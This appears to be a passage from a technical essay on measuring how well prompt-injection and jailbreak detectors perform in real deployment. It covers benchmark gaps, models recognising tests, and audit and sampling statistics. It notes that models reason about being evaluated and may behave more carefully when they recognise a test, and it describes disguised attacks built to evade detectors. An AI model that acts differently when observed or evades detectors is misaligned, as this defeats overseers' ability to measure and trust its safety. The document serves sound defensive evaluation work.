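Williams and colleagues also checked whether their simulated conversations looked like tests. They gave GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and tasks and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the items in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The traditional tests included coding benchmarks, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming. Many were easy to recognize by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request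 for a file named "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as evaluations were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. But the models also reasoned about how someone would assess them in 62% to 76% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. In the simulated conversations, every measure of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real conversations.

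Test recognition matters most for safeguards when an evaluator measures attack success against the whole system. If the model behind the detector is more careful because it recognizes a test, fewer attacks will succeed and the safeguards will look better than they are. A simple text classifier cannot recognize a test, but the same formatting can affect its output. The high recognition rates are therefore similar to Fomin's finding that a classifier could usually identify an item's source.

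### Why a replay can't predict new attacks

Deployment simulation predicts how a model will handle the requests it receives. It doesn't measure whether a detector catches attacks, and the past traffic it uses doesn't include future attackers.

An operator could still run old traffic through a new detector. This should forecast the flag rate well, since people asking for recipes won't reword their requests when the detector changes. It is a less reliable guide to attacks, because some people the old safeguard stopped will have given up, and some whose attacks succeed now will try something else once the new detector blocks them. New features can also attract new attacks. If an assistant gains access to email, for example, its old conversations won't contain injections hidden in emails. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the method would still work after a sudden change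 in what a model can do.

Even if nothing changes between testing and deployment, a simulation can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a detector trained on old jailbreaks gets worse at catching new ones. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless WildChat queries, all dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data and not updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks initially and 5.5% nine months later. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose about 27-fold, although its detection rate fell only from 99.8% to 94.5%.

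The timing of the attacks is partly artificial because, for many of the jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues used archived pages from a sharing website and sampled each day's attacks in proportion to users' votes. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so the decline doesn't reflect deliberate evasion. Retraining every week on the detector's own labels prevented most of the decline, cutting the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Retraining worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones, and Piet and colleagues warn that it fails when an attack is completely new.

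They would have preferred to test on model providers' own traffic but considered this infeasible for privacy reasons. OpenAI could run its simulation because it already had the conversations.

### Benchmark scores and production attacks

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, from the Chinese security company Sangfor, is the closest match to the missing detector study. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on six public benchmarks and on labelled examples of six threats from Sangfor's production traffic. Three of the threats are disguises, in which people rewrite harmful requests in classical Chinese, as role-play or as mathematics. The other three are types of content that Sangfor's guardrail hadn't learned to block, such as help with gambling. The table shows the average F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) for the six benchmarks and for the six threats.

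| Guard | Public benchmarks | Production threats |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.4 | 72.9 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B | 86.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 83.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.2 | 46.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 70.2 | 32.0 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 37.9 | 16.5 |
| Sangfor's guardrail, original | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| Sangfor's guardrail, after six updates | 86.8 | 97.9 |

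The benchmarks predicted the ranking of the eight outside guards quite well, with only YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B moving by more than one place. They were much worse at predicting the scores, which fell by 16 to 38 points. Language probably explains part of the agreement on ranking, since Llama Guard and ShieldGemma focus on English and handled Sangfor's mix of Chinese and English poorly.

The last two rows give a reason not to rely on the order, because two versions of Sangfor's guardrail had similar benchmark averages but very different results on the production threats. After training on generated examples of those threats, the guardrail improved by about 40 points on them, while its benchmark average rose by only 1.5 points.

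These production scores don't measure the guardrail's performance on all of Sangfor's traffic, because the test items aren't a random sample. Ming and colleagues say the sets contain harmful requests that the guardrail let through and harmless ones it wrongly flagged, plus some harmless examples written by staff. That can't be true of every item. The original guardrail was in production when Sangfor found the classical Chinese attacks, yet it scored 72.7 on that set. It would have scored zero if it had missed every harmful request.

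F1 also makes weak detectors hard to judge. Given the share of harmful requests in each set, flagging every request would give an average F1 of 71.3, higher than seven of the eight outside guards scored. One set consists of false claims about which country a territory belongs to, such as a question that treats Chongqing as part of South Korea. Sangfor's clients need to block these, but a general-purpose guard may have no rule against them. Without that set, the gap for YuFeng-XGuard-8B shrinks from about 16 points to 3.

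Ming and colleagues also generated classical Chinese attacks with a published method. Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 61.1 on these, which means it caught 44% of them, since a set with no harmless items can't produce false alarms. Its F1 of 93.4 on the production set means it caught at least 88% of the attacks there. A developer who used the generated attacks to estimate detection of the real ones would have been far too pessimistic.

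Uber also reports better results in production than in testing. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that blocks both attacks and requests outside an agent's job, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for medical advice. On a mostly synthetic benchmark of 2,180 messages, it wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages and wrongly allowed 4.7% of those it should have blocked. Pal and colleagues report that these rates were below 1% and 2%, respectively, in production.

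The benchmark may be harder than production traffic because it includes 288 messages that would be fine for one agent but are out of scope for another, and these are more difficult to spot than random off-topic questions. But the production agents also differ from the four in the benchmark, and Pal and colleagues don't say how many production messages they labelled. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that synthetic tests can underestimate performance in deployment, and it can't be used to estimate how much to correct their results.

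### Evidence from other detectors

Detection of deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered, is a clearer example of benchmark scores failing to carry over to deployment. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected real and fake media that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, including 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. They tested nine open-source detectors on this collection and compared the results with those on each detector's original test data.

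The detectors' average AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.53, barely better than chance. One audio detector fell from a near-perfect 1.00 to 0.43, slightly worse than chance. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites later audits of commercial tools that also found a gap between benchmark results and performance in real use.

Some of the fall reflects how Chandra and colleagues collected the media. People don't usually ask for help with a video that is obviously fake or genuine, so the items are harder than average. The older test sets also lacked things that are common online. Even after retraining, audio detectors were about 18 points less accurate on clips with background music, and image detectors were 9 points less accurate on pictures with text over them.

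When Chandra and colleagues retrained the detectors on 60% of the new collection and tested them on the rest, the three audio detectors reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.92. The original audio detectors had therefore failed largely because of their training data. Two of the three image detectors reached an AUC of only 0.56 after retraining. The best commercial detectors reached accuracies of 78% on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure may be too high, because some audio counted as fake only if at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

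McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognize situations where a model's answer could cause serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. The probes reached an average AUC above 0.91 on six other datasets, most of them written by people.

McKenzie and colleagues tried to remove construction artifacts. When they asked GPT-4o directly for examples, it relied too much on particular words. They instead had it invent varied situations first, then filtered out examples that a word-counting classifier found too easy. Some shortcuts remained. For example, the probe labeled a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but changed its answer when they removed the word "emergency".

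AUC also doesn't measure performance at a particular false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. The test was easier than deployment in some ways. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, McKenzie and colleagues removed cases it found ambiguous, and half of the remaining test items were high-stakes. The study also tested detection of high-stakes conversations rather than attacks, and most people who ask for medical advice have no reason to hide it from a detector.

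### What stayed the same between test and use

These studies differ most in how much of the test carried over to the data that the researchers compared it with.

| Study | Stayed the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, recent chats | Product, grader, source of users | Model, date, some tools | Average error of 1.75 times |
| Williams and colleagues, WildChat | Grader, general kind of use | Users, product, date, model | Average error of 2.44 times |
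| McKenzie and colleagues | Labeller, definition of high stakes | Source and style of the text | AUC above 0.91 |
| Piet and colleagues | Data sources, definition of a jailbreak | Date of the attacks | Misses up from 0.2% to 5.5% |
| Ming and colleagues | Guard models | Attacks, banned content, harmless text | F1 down by 16 to 38 points |
| Chandra and colleagues | Detectors, real-or-fake question | Generation tools, type of media, selection | AUC down from 0.96 to 0.53 |

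Forecasts tended to be more accurate when test and deployment had more in common, but the studies use different measures, so the table doesn't show which differences matter most. Comparisons within one study are better evidence. Williams and colleagues used the same models and grader for WildChat and for recent chats, so the difference in error comes mainly from the conversations. McKenzie and colleagues kept the same probe design and improved the results significantly by adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the kind of data they were testing on.

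Detectors are more likely to keep their ranking when their initial scores are far apart. In Ming and colleagues' study, the outside guards scored between 38 and 88 on the public benchmarks, so most stayed in order even though their scores fell by large and uneven amounts. In Chandra and colleagues' study, the image detectors started between 0.94 and 0.99, and their order reversed on the circulating images.

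## Estimating real detection rates from imperfect data

Most evaluators lack conversations like those OpenAI used for deployment simulation, but they can still use a benchmark score to estimate a range for the real detection rate. An operator with live traffic can narrow that range by paying people to label a sample of the traffic. This section starts with methods that need only a synthetic dataset.

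### Averaging over several plausible mixtures

An evaluator with only synthetic data can report a detection rate for each attack type. The evaluator can then average these rates for several mixtures of attacks that might occur in deployment, weighting each rate by that type's share of the mixture. The detector in the earlier example caught 95% of jailbreaks and 40% of indirect prompt injections.

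| Share of attacks that are injections | Total detection rate |
|---|---|
| 20% (the benchmark's own mix) | 84.0% |
| 30% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 67.5% |
| 70% | 56.5% |

An evaluator who expects injections to make up between 30% and 70% of attacks would report an overall detection rate of about 57% to 79%, which is below the benchmark's headline figure of 84%. An evaluator who doesn't know the share of each attack type can say only that the overall rate is between 40% and 95%, the lowest and highest rates for any type.

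Plausible mixtures of attacks can come from incident reports, contests, surveys of the web or the operator's own alarms. Each source is biased in a different way, so it makes sense to compute a total detection rate for each instead of blending them into one best guess.

Attack types missing from the test widen the range, because their detection rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. If they make up a share u of real attacks, the total lies between (1 − u) × lowest total and (1 − u) × highest total + u. If u is 10%, the range of 57% to 79% becomes 51% to 81%.

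These corrections address only the change in attack mix, which is one of the two parts of the gap. They assume that the detector catches each type of attack as often in deployment as in the test. Rates measured on datasets held out of training are safer to use because they already include some of the drop on unfamiliar attacks. An evaluator can also recompute the table with every rate ten percentage points lower, which would move the bottom of the first range to about 47%.

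### Importance weighting

Real attacks may differ from a benchmark in length, language and carrier all at once, and a table of types soon gets unwieldy. Importance weighting does the same job one attack at a time. Each attack in the test gets a weight:

weight = share of such attacks in deployment ÷ share of such attacks in the test

The estimated detection rate is the total weight of caught attacks divided by the total weight of all attacks. Suppose the benchmark has 800 jailbreaks, of which the detector catches 760, and 200 injections, of which it catches 80. If injections make up 70% of real attacks, each jailbreak has a weight of 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375 and each injection a weight of 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5. The weighted rate is (760 × 0.375 + 80 × 3.5) ÷ 1,000 = 56.5%, the same as the last row of the table.

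Large weights make the estimate noisy because a few attacks then determine the result. The number of equally weighted attacks that would be as informative is commonly approximated as (Σ weight)² ÷ Σ weight². Here that number is about 390, so reweighting makes the 1,000 attacks less than half as informative. If the benchmark had contained only 20 injections, the number would be about 41.

Weighting can't correct for an attack type that is missing from the test, because there are no examples of it to weight. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) gives the general condition that anything that can occur in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the sample. Broad categories can hide a violation of this condition. If a benchmark's injections are all in emails and the real ones are all in calendar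 invitations, an evaluator who groups both under "injection" will get a normal-looking estimate that doesn't measure detection in calendar invitations.

The deployment shares are also hard to get, because traffic logs show how common emails are among everything a model reads, not among attacks.

### How much a clean test proves

Reweighting treats each rate as exact, although it comes from a limited number of attacks. The easiest case to analyse is a perfect score. If a detector misses none of n independent attacks, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is

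1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After a perfect score, the upper bound on the miss rate is the highest rate at which that score would still happen 5% of the time. For 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, Kaur gives a bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The bounds for individual attack types are much looser because each type has fewer examples. For example, a perfect score on 20 attacks gives a bound of 14%.

The trials also have to be independent. For prompts that come in families of paraphrases, the correction mentioned earlier divides the number of prompts by

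1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. When ρ is 0, every prompt counts in full. When it is 1, each family counts as a single prompt. Suppose the 520 prompts come in 20 families of 26, with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 3.5, so the effective sample size is about 149.

Kaur advises against putting 149 into the exact formula for the bound, which would give 2.0%, because the formula is defined for a whole number of independent trials and the correction is only an approximation for variances. A model that lets the miss rate vary between families, such as the beta-binomial, is better. In this example it gives a bound of about 1.2%, twice the figure for independent prompts.

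Even a large test can easily miss rare failures. Kaur calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 520 independent trials without a failure only 0.5% of the time. This would happen 59% of the time at a failure rate of 0.1%, and 95% of the time at 0.01%. Seeing no failures in 520 trials is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. Reducing the chance of seeing no failures to 5% takes 299 trials at the 1% rate and nearly 30,000 at the 0.01% rate.

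A good red team can provide more evidence than thousands of extra prompts. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign has a 90% chance of breaking a system with an unacceptable weakness and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unacceptable fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign would instead break an acceptable system 85% of the time, its failure lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.5. A tester can estimate the 90% figure by running the same campaign on a system known to be weak. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such reference systems but almost never publish how often their tests succeed on them.

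### Auditing traffic that raised no alarm

Once a product is live, its operator can look for missed attacks directly, but reviewing only the alarms isn't enough. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels on selected items alone can't put any useful limit on what the selection missed. Reviewers who check only flagged items would see the same thing even if every unflagged item were an attack.

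Medical researchers call the error from ignoring how cases were chosen for verification "partial verification bias". *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains that patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive test, so the patients whose true condition is known aren't typical of everyone tested. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, simulated the problem for programs that search medical records for a disease. Ignoring how reviewers had selected the records overstated the detection rate by an average of 13 percentage points.

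Their remedy is to review every flagged record and a random sample of the unflagged ones. For a detector, the calculation is

estimated misses = unflagged items × (attacks found in the sample ÷ items in the sample)

detection rate ≈ attacks caught ÷ (attacks caught + estimated misses)

Suppose 90 alarms are real attacks, and a million items raised no alarm. Reviewers check a random 3,000 of the million and find no attacks. The formula gives a detection rate of 100%, but by the bound for a clean sample, up to 0.1% of the unflagged items could still be attacks. That would be about 1,000 misses, so the detection rate could be as low as 90 ÷ 1,090, or 8%. If the reviewers had found one attack, the estimate would have been 333 misses and a detection rate of 21%.

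Attacks make up less than 0.1% of traffic, so a detector could miss every attack and still have a miss rate below 0.1% of traffic. The next table shows how many items reviewers would have to check, without finding any attacks, to support stronger claims.

| Unflagged items checked | Misses still possible | Lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 30,000 | 98 | 48% |
| 125,000 | 22 | 80% |
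| 300,000 | 8 | 92% |

At a minute per item, 125,000 checks would take one person about a year of full-time work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that cleverer ways of choosing items can't avoid this work. Without assumptions about where the misses are, ruling out a given number of misses requires checking a number of items roughly proportional to the unflagged total divided by that number of misses, even if the auditor chooses each item after seeing the labels on earlier ones.

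An operator can make the total smaller, though. Indirect prompt injections arrive only in outside material, so an audit for them can leave out every exchange in which the model read none. If that removes 90% of the traffic, a clean sample of 3,000 allows about 98 misses instead of 1,000, and the lowest possible detection rate rises from 8% to 48%.

Audits of this kind give noisy estimates even when the target is fairly common. Tang and colleagues had complete labels for 2,503 breast cancer patients, 108 of whom had a recurrence within three years. The program they tested caught 63% of these recurrences. They then pretended not to know the labels and repeatedly drew samples of 125 unflagged patients. In the middle 95% of repetitions, the estimated detection rate ranged from 45% to 87%.

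### Reviewers who miss attacks

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers recognize every attack they see. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many more items need checking when they don't. To rule out a problem that affects 5% of items, a perfect reviewer has to check 59 items and find nothing, while a reviewer who notices only half of the problems has to check 119. In the example with a million unflagged items, a reviewer that unreliable would raise the number of possible misses from about 1,000 to about 2,000 and lower the worst-case detection rate from 8% to 4%.

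Using a language model as the reviewer makes large audits affordable, but a 50% catch rate is realistic for such a reviewer. Mohl and colleagues gave two models the same instructions for spotting cases where an AI agent had access to the answers to a test it was taking. Against human labels, one model caught 70% of the cases and the other 42%. An operator could audit the reviewing model in the same way, by having people check a random sample of the items it passed.

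The operator also has to leave the detector unchanged during the audit. If the developer retrains it on misses that reviewers found, those labels can no longer measure how good the new version is, and it needs a fresh sample. Repeating this process until a sample comes back clean is also a problem, because the process tends to stop when luck makes the results look good. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes this problem in legal document searches. A bad detector with a 5% chance of passing each audit has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five if retraining doesn't improve it.

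### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Most of a million unflagged items are obviously harmless, and checking them is a poor use of reviewers' time. If missed attacks tend to score just below the threshold, the operator can sample that part of the traffic more heavily and correct for it afterwards. The estimate becomes

estimated misses = Σ over groups of (items in the group ÷ items checked in the group) × attacks found in the group

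Suppose 20,000 of the million unflagged items score close to the threshold and contain 50 missed attacks, while the other 980,000 contain 10. A random sample of 3,000 would usually include about 60 items from the first group, and five times out of six it would contain no attacks. If reviewers instead check 750 items near the threshold and 2,250 of the rest, they have about an 85% chance of finding at least one attack. To estimate the total number missed, they count each attack found near the threshold as about 27 and each one found elsewhere as about 436.

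The estimate's typical error (standard deviation) falls from about 141 misses to 75. A purely random audit would need about 10,600 items to match that. Checking even more items near the threshold, with 2,000 there and 1,000 elsewhere, would raise the typical error to about 101, because each of the few attacks found elsewhere represents many unchecked items.

Sampling more heavily near the threshold gives a better estimate if misses are where the operator expects them, but a slightly weaker guarantee if they aren't. If reviewers find no attacks among the 2,250 low-scoring items, that group could still contain about 1,300 misses. If they find none in a random sample of 3,000, the whole million could contain about 1,000.

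*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends the same method for estimating how many rule-breaking comments a platform misses. It explains that a bad detector's scores can make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because people make the final decision about each item. This is true only if every item has some chance of selection, so an operator who skips the low-scoring items will never find any attacks among them.

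The method's benefit varies widely in practice. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested a version that groups items and favours suspicious ones within each group. On handwritten digits, it was as precise as a random sample nine times as large. On a breast cancer dataset, favouring suspicious items without grouping them did slightly worse than random sampling, because the scores were a poor guide to the errors. In simulations with informative scores, Tang and colleagues found that error fell by only about 4% on average, and they found no consistent gain on real patient data.

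Clumsy attacks that barely escaped an alarm should score near the threshold. An attacker who tuned a message against the detector may have pushed its score almost to zero, where it looks like any other message. An operator can find out which kind of missed attack is more common by first using part of the budget on a purely random sample, as Tang and colleagues do.

### Capture-recapture with two detectors

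Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that software engineers have used the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of faults in a program. An operator who runs two detectors on the same traffic can use this method to estimate the number of attacks without reading any unflagged items.

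Suppose reviewers confirm that one detector caught 80 attacks and another caught 60, with 48 in common. The first detector caught 48 of the second one's 60, or 80%. If it catches 80% of all attacks, its own 80 must be 80% of the total, so the total is 100. In general,

estimated total = (caught by A × caught by B) ÷ caught by both = (80 × 60) ÷ 48 = 100

Together the detectors found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 attacks, so about eight of the estimated 100 got past both. The formula tends to be wrong when the overlap is small. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard correction, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. Here it only changes the estimate from 100 to 99.8.

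The method assumes that the detectors are independent, so an attack caught by one is no more likely than any other attack to be caught by the other. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) warns that this assumption is often doubtful and that the estimated total is biased when it is wrong. For attack detectors, it is very doubtful. Suppose the traffic also contains 100 attacks hidden in images, and both detectors read only text. Their counts are still 80, 60 and 48, so the estimated total is still 100, although the true total is 200. The first detector's estimated detection rate is then 80%, twice its true rate of 40%.

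The estimate is also too low when the blind spot is only partial. If each detector catches 10% of those extra attacks, independently of the other, the detectors are expected to catch 90 and 70 attacks, with 49 caught by both. The estimated total is then 129, still far below the true 200. Detectors with opposite strengths make the estimate too high. For example, one detector might catch 80% of 100 jailbreaks and 20% of 100 injections, while the other does the reverse. Each catches 100 attacks with only 32 in common, so the estimated total is 313 instead of 200.

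Shared blind spots are the more likely problem, since developers often train detectors on the same public attacks and sometimes build them on the same base model. An operator would do better to pair a text classifier with a source that works differently, such as user complaints or records of unusual tool calls. But an attack with no noticeable effects would escape both of those sources, and its wording might well be subtle enough to escape the classifier too.

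Doerfler and colleagues guarantee independence by replacing the second detector with a random sample. They apply this to cancer recurrences, combining hospital reports with a review of 200 randomly chosen patients. For rare attacks, this method again requires auditing many items. If a million items contain 150 attacks, a random sample of 3,000 will contain fewer than one on average, so there will usually be no attacks found by both the detector and the sample from which to calculate an estimate.

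### Planting known attacks in live traffic

Airports routinely use software to insert pictures of guns, knives and explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags, partly to measure how many the screeners find (Riz à Porta, Sterchi et al., 2018). An operator can similarly send known attacks through a live product, using test accounts and instructions that would do no damage if the model followed them. For example, an injected email could contain an instruction for an assistant to send a meaningless word to an address the operator controls.

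The detection rate on planted attacks is the share caught, with the same limits on precision as any other sample. Planted attacks have an advantage over a benchmark because they go through everything a real attack would. The product may cut off long documents, drop hidden text, use an outdated threshold or fail to deliver an alarm. If a detector catches 95% of a set of attacks in the laboratory but only 70% when the same attacks are planted, the attacks can't be the reason for the difference, and the operator should check the rest of the system.

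Operators can also use planted attacks to estimate how often reviewers recognize an attack. If an operator mixes 40 planted attacks into an audit sample and the reviewers recognize 30, the reviewers' detection rate is about 75%. The operator can then divide the estimated number of misses by 0.75 to account for attacks the reviewers overlooked.

It is even possible to estimate the number of real attacks this way:

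estimated real attacks = real attacks caught ÷ share of planted attacks caught

If a detector catches 90 real attacks and 80% of the planted ones, the estimate is about 113 real attacks, of which it missed about 23. This estimate is reliable only if planted attacks are as hard to catch as real ones. The tester chooses the planted attacks, so they have the same bias as a synthetic dataset. If the tester plants only familiar attacks and real attackers use new ones, the detector will catch a larger share of the planted attacks than of the real ones, and the estimate of misses will be too low. Planting attacks also doesn't show how common each type of real attack is.

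The image, account or email that carries a planted attack can also reveal that it is a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that baggage screeners shouldn't be able to spot a fake threat from visual traces left by the software that inserted it. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger describe a later experiment with images from an international airport and note that some of the images do look artificial. The equivalent for a detector would be construction artifacts in live traffic, such as test accounts with no history or planted emails that all come from one sender.

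### What an evaluation report should state

Most of these calculations need only counts that the evaluator already has, but developers seldom publish those counts. Kaur reviewed nine safety documents published by AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly results were correlated.

Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is what users would experience.

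For an outsider to check a claimed detection rate, the report should state:

- The detector's version and threshold, and what the product passes to it.
- The number of attacks tested and caught for each type, and whether each one is a prompt, a response or a whole campaign.
- How many templates or families the attacks come from, and whether any of them were also in the training data.
- The false-alarm rate at the same threshold, and where the harmless traffic came from.
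- The mixture behind any average, the result under other plausible mixtures, and the attack types that the test leaves out.
- For an audit of live traffic, the number of flagged and unflagged items, how reviewers chose which to check, how many attacks they found, and how many planted attacks they recognized.
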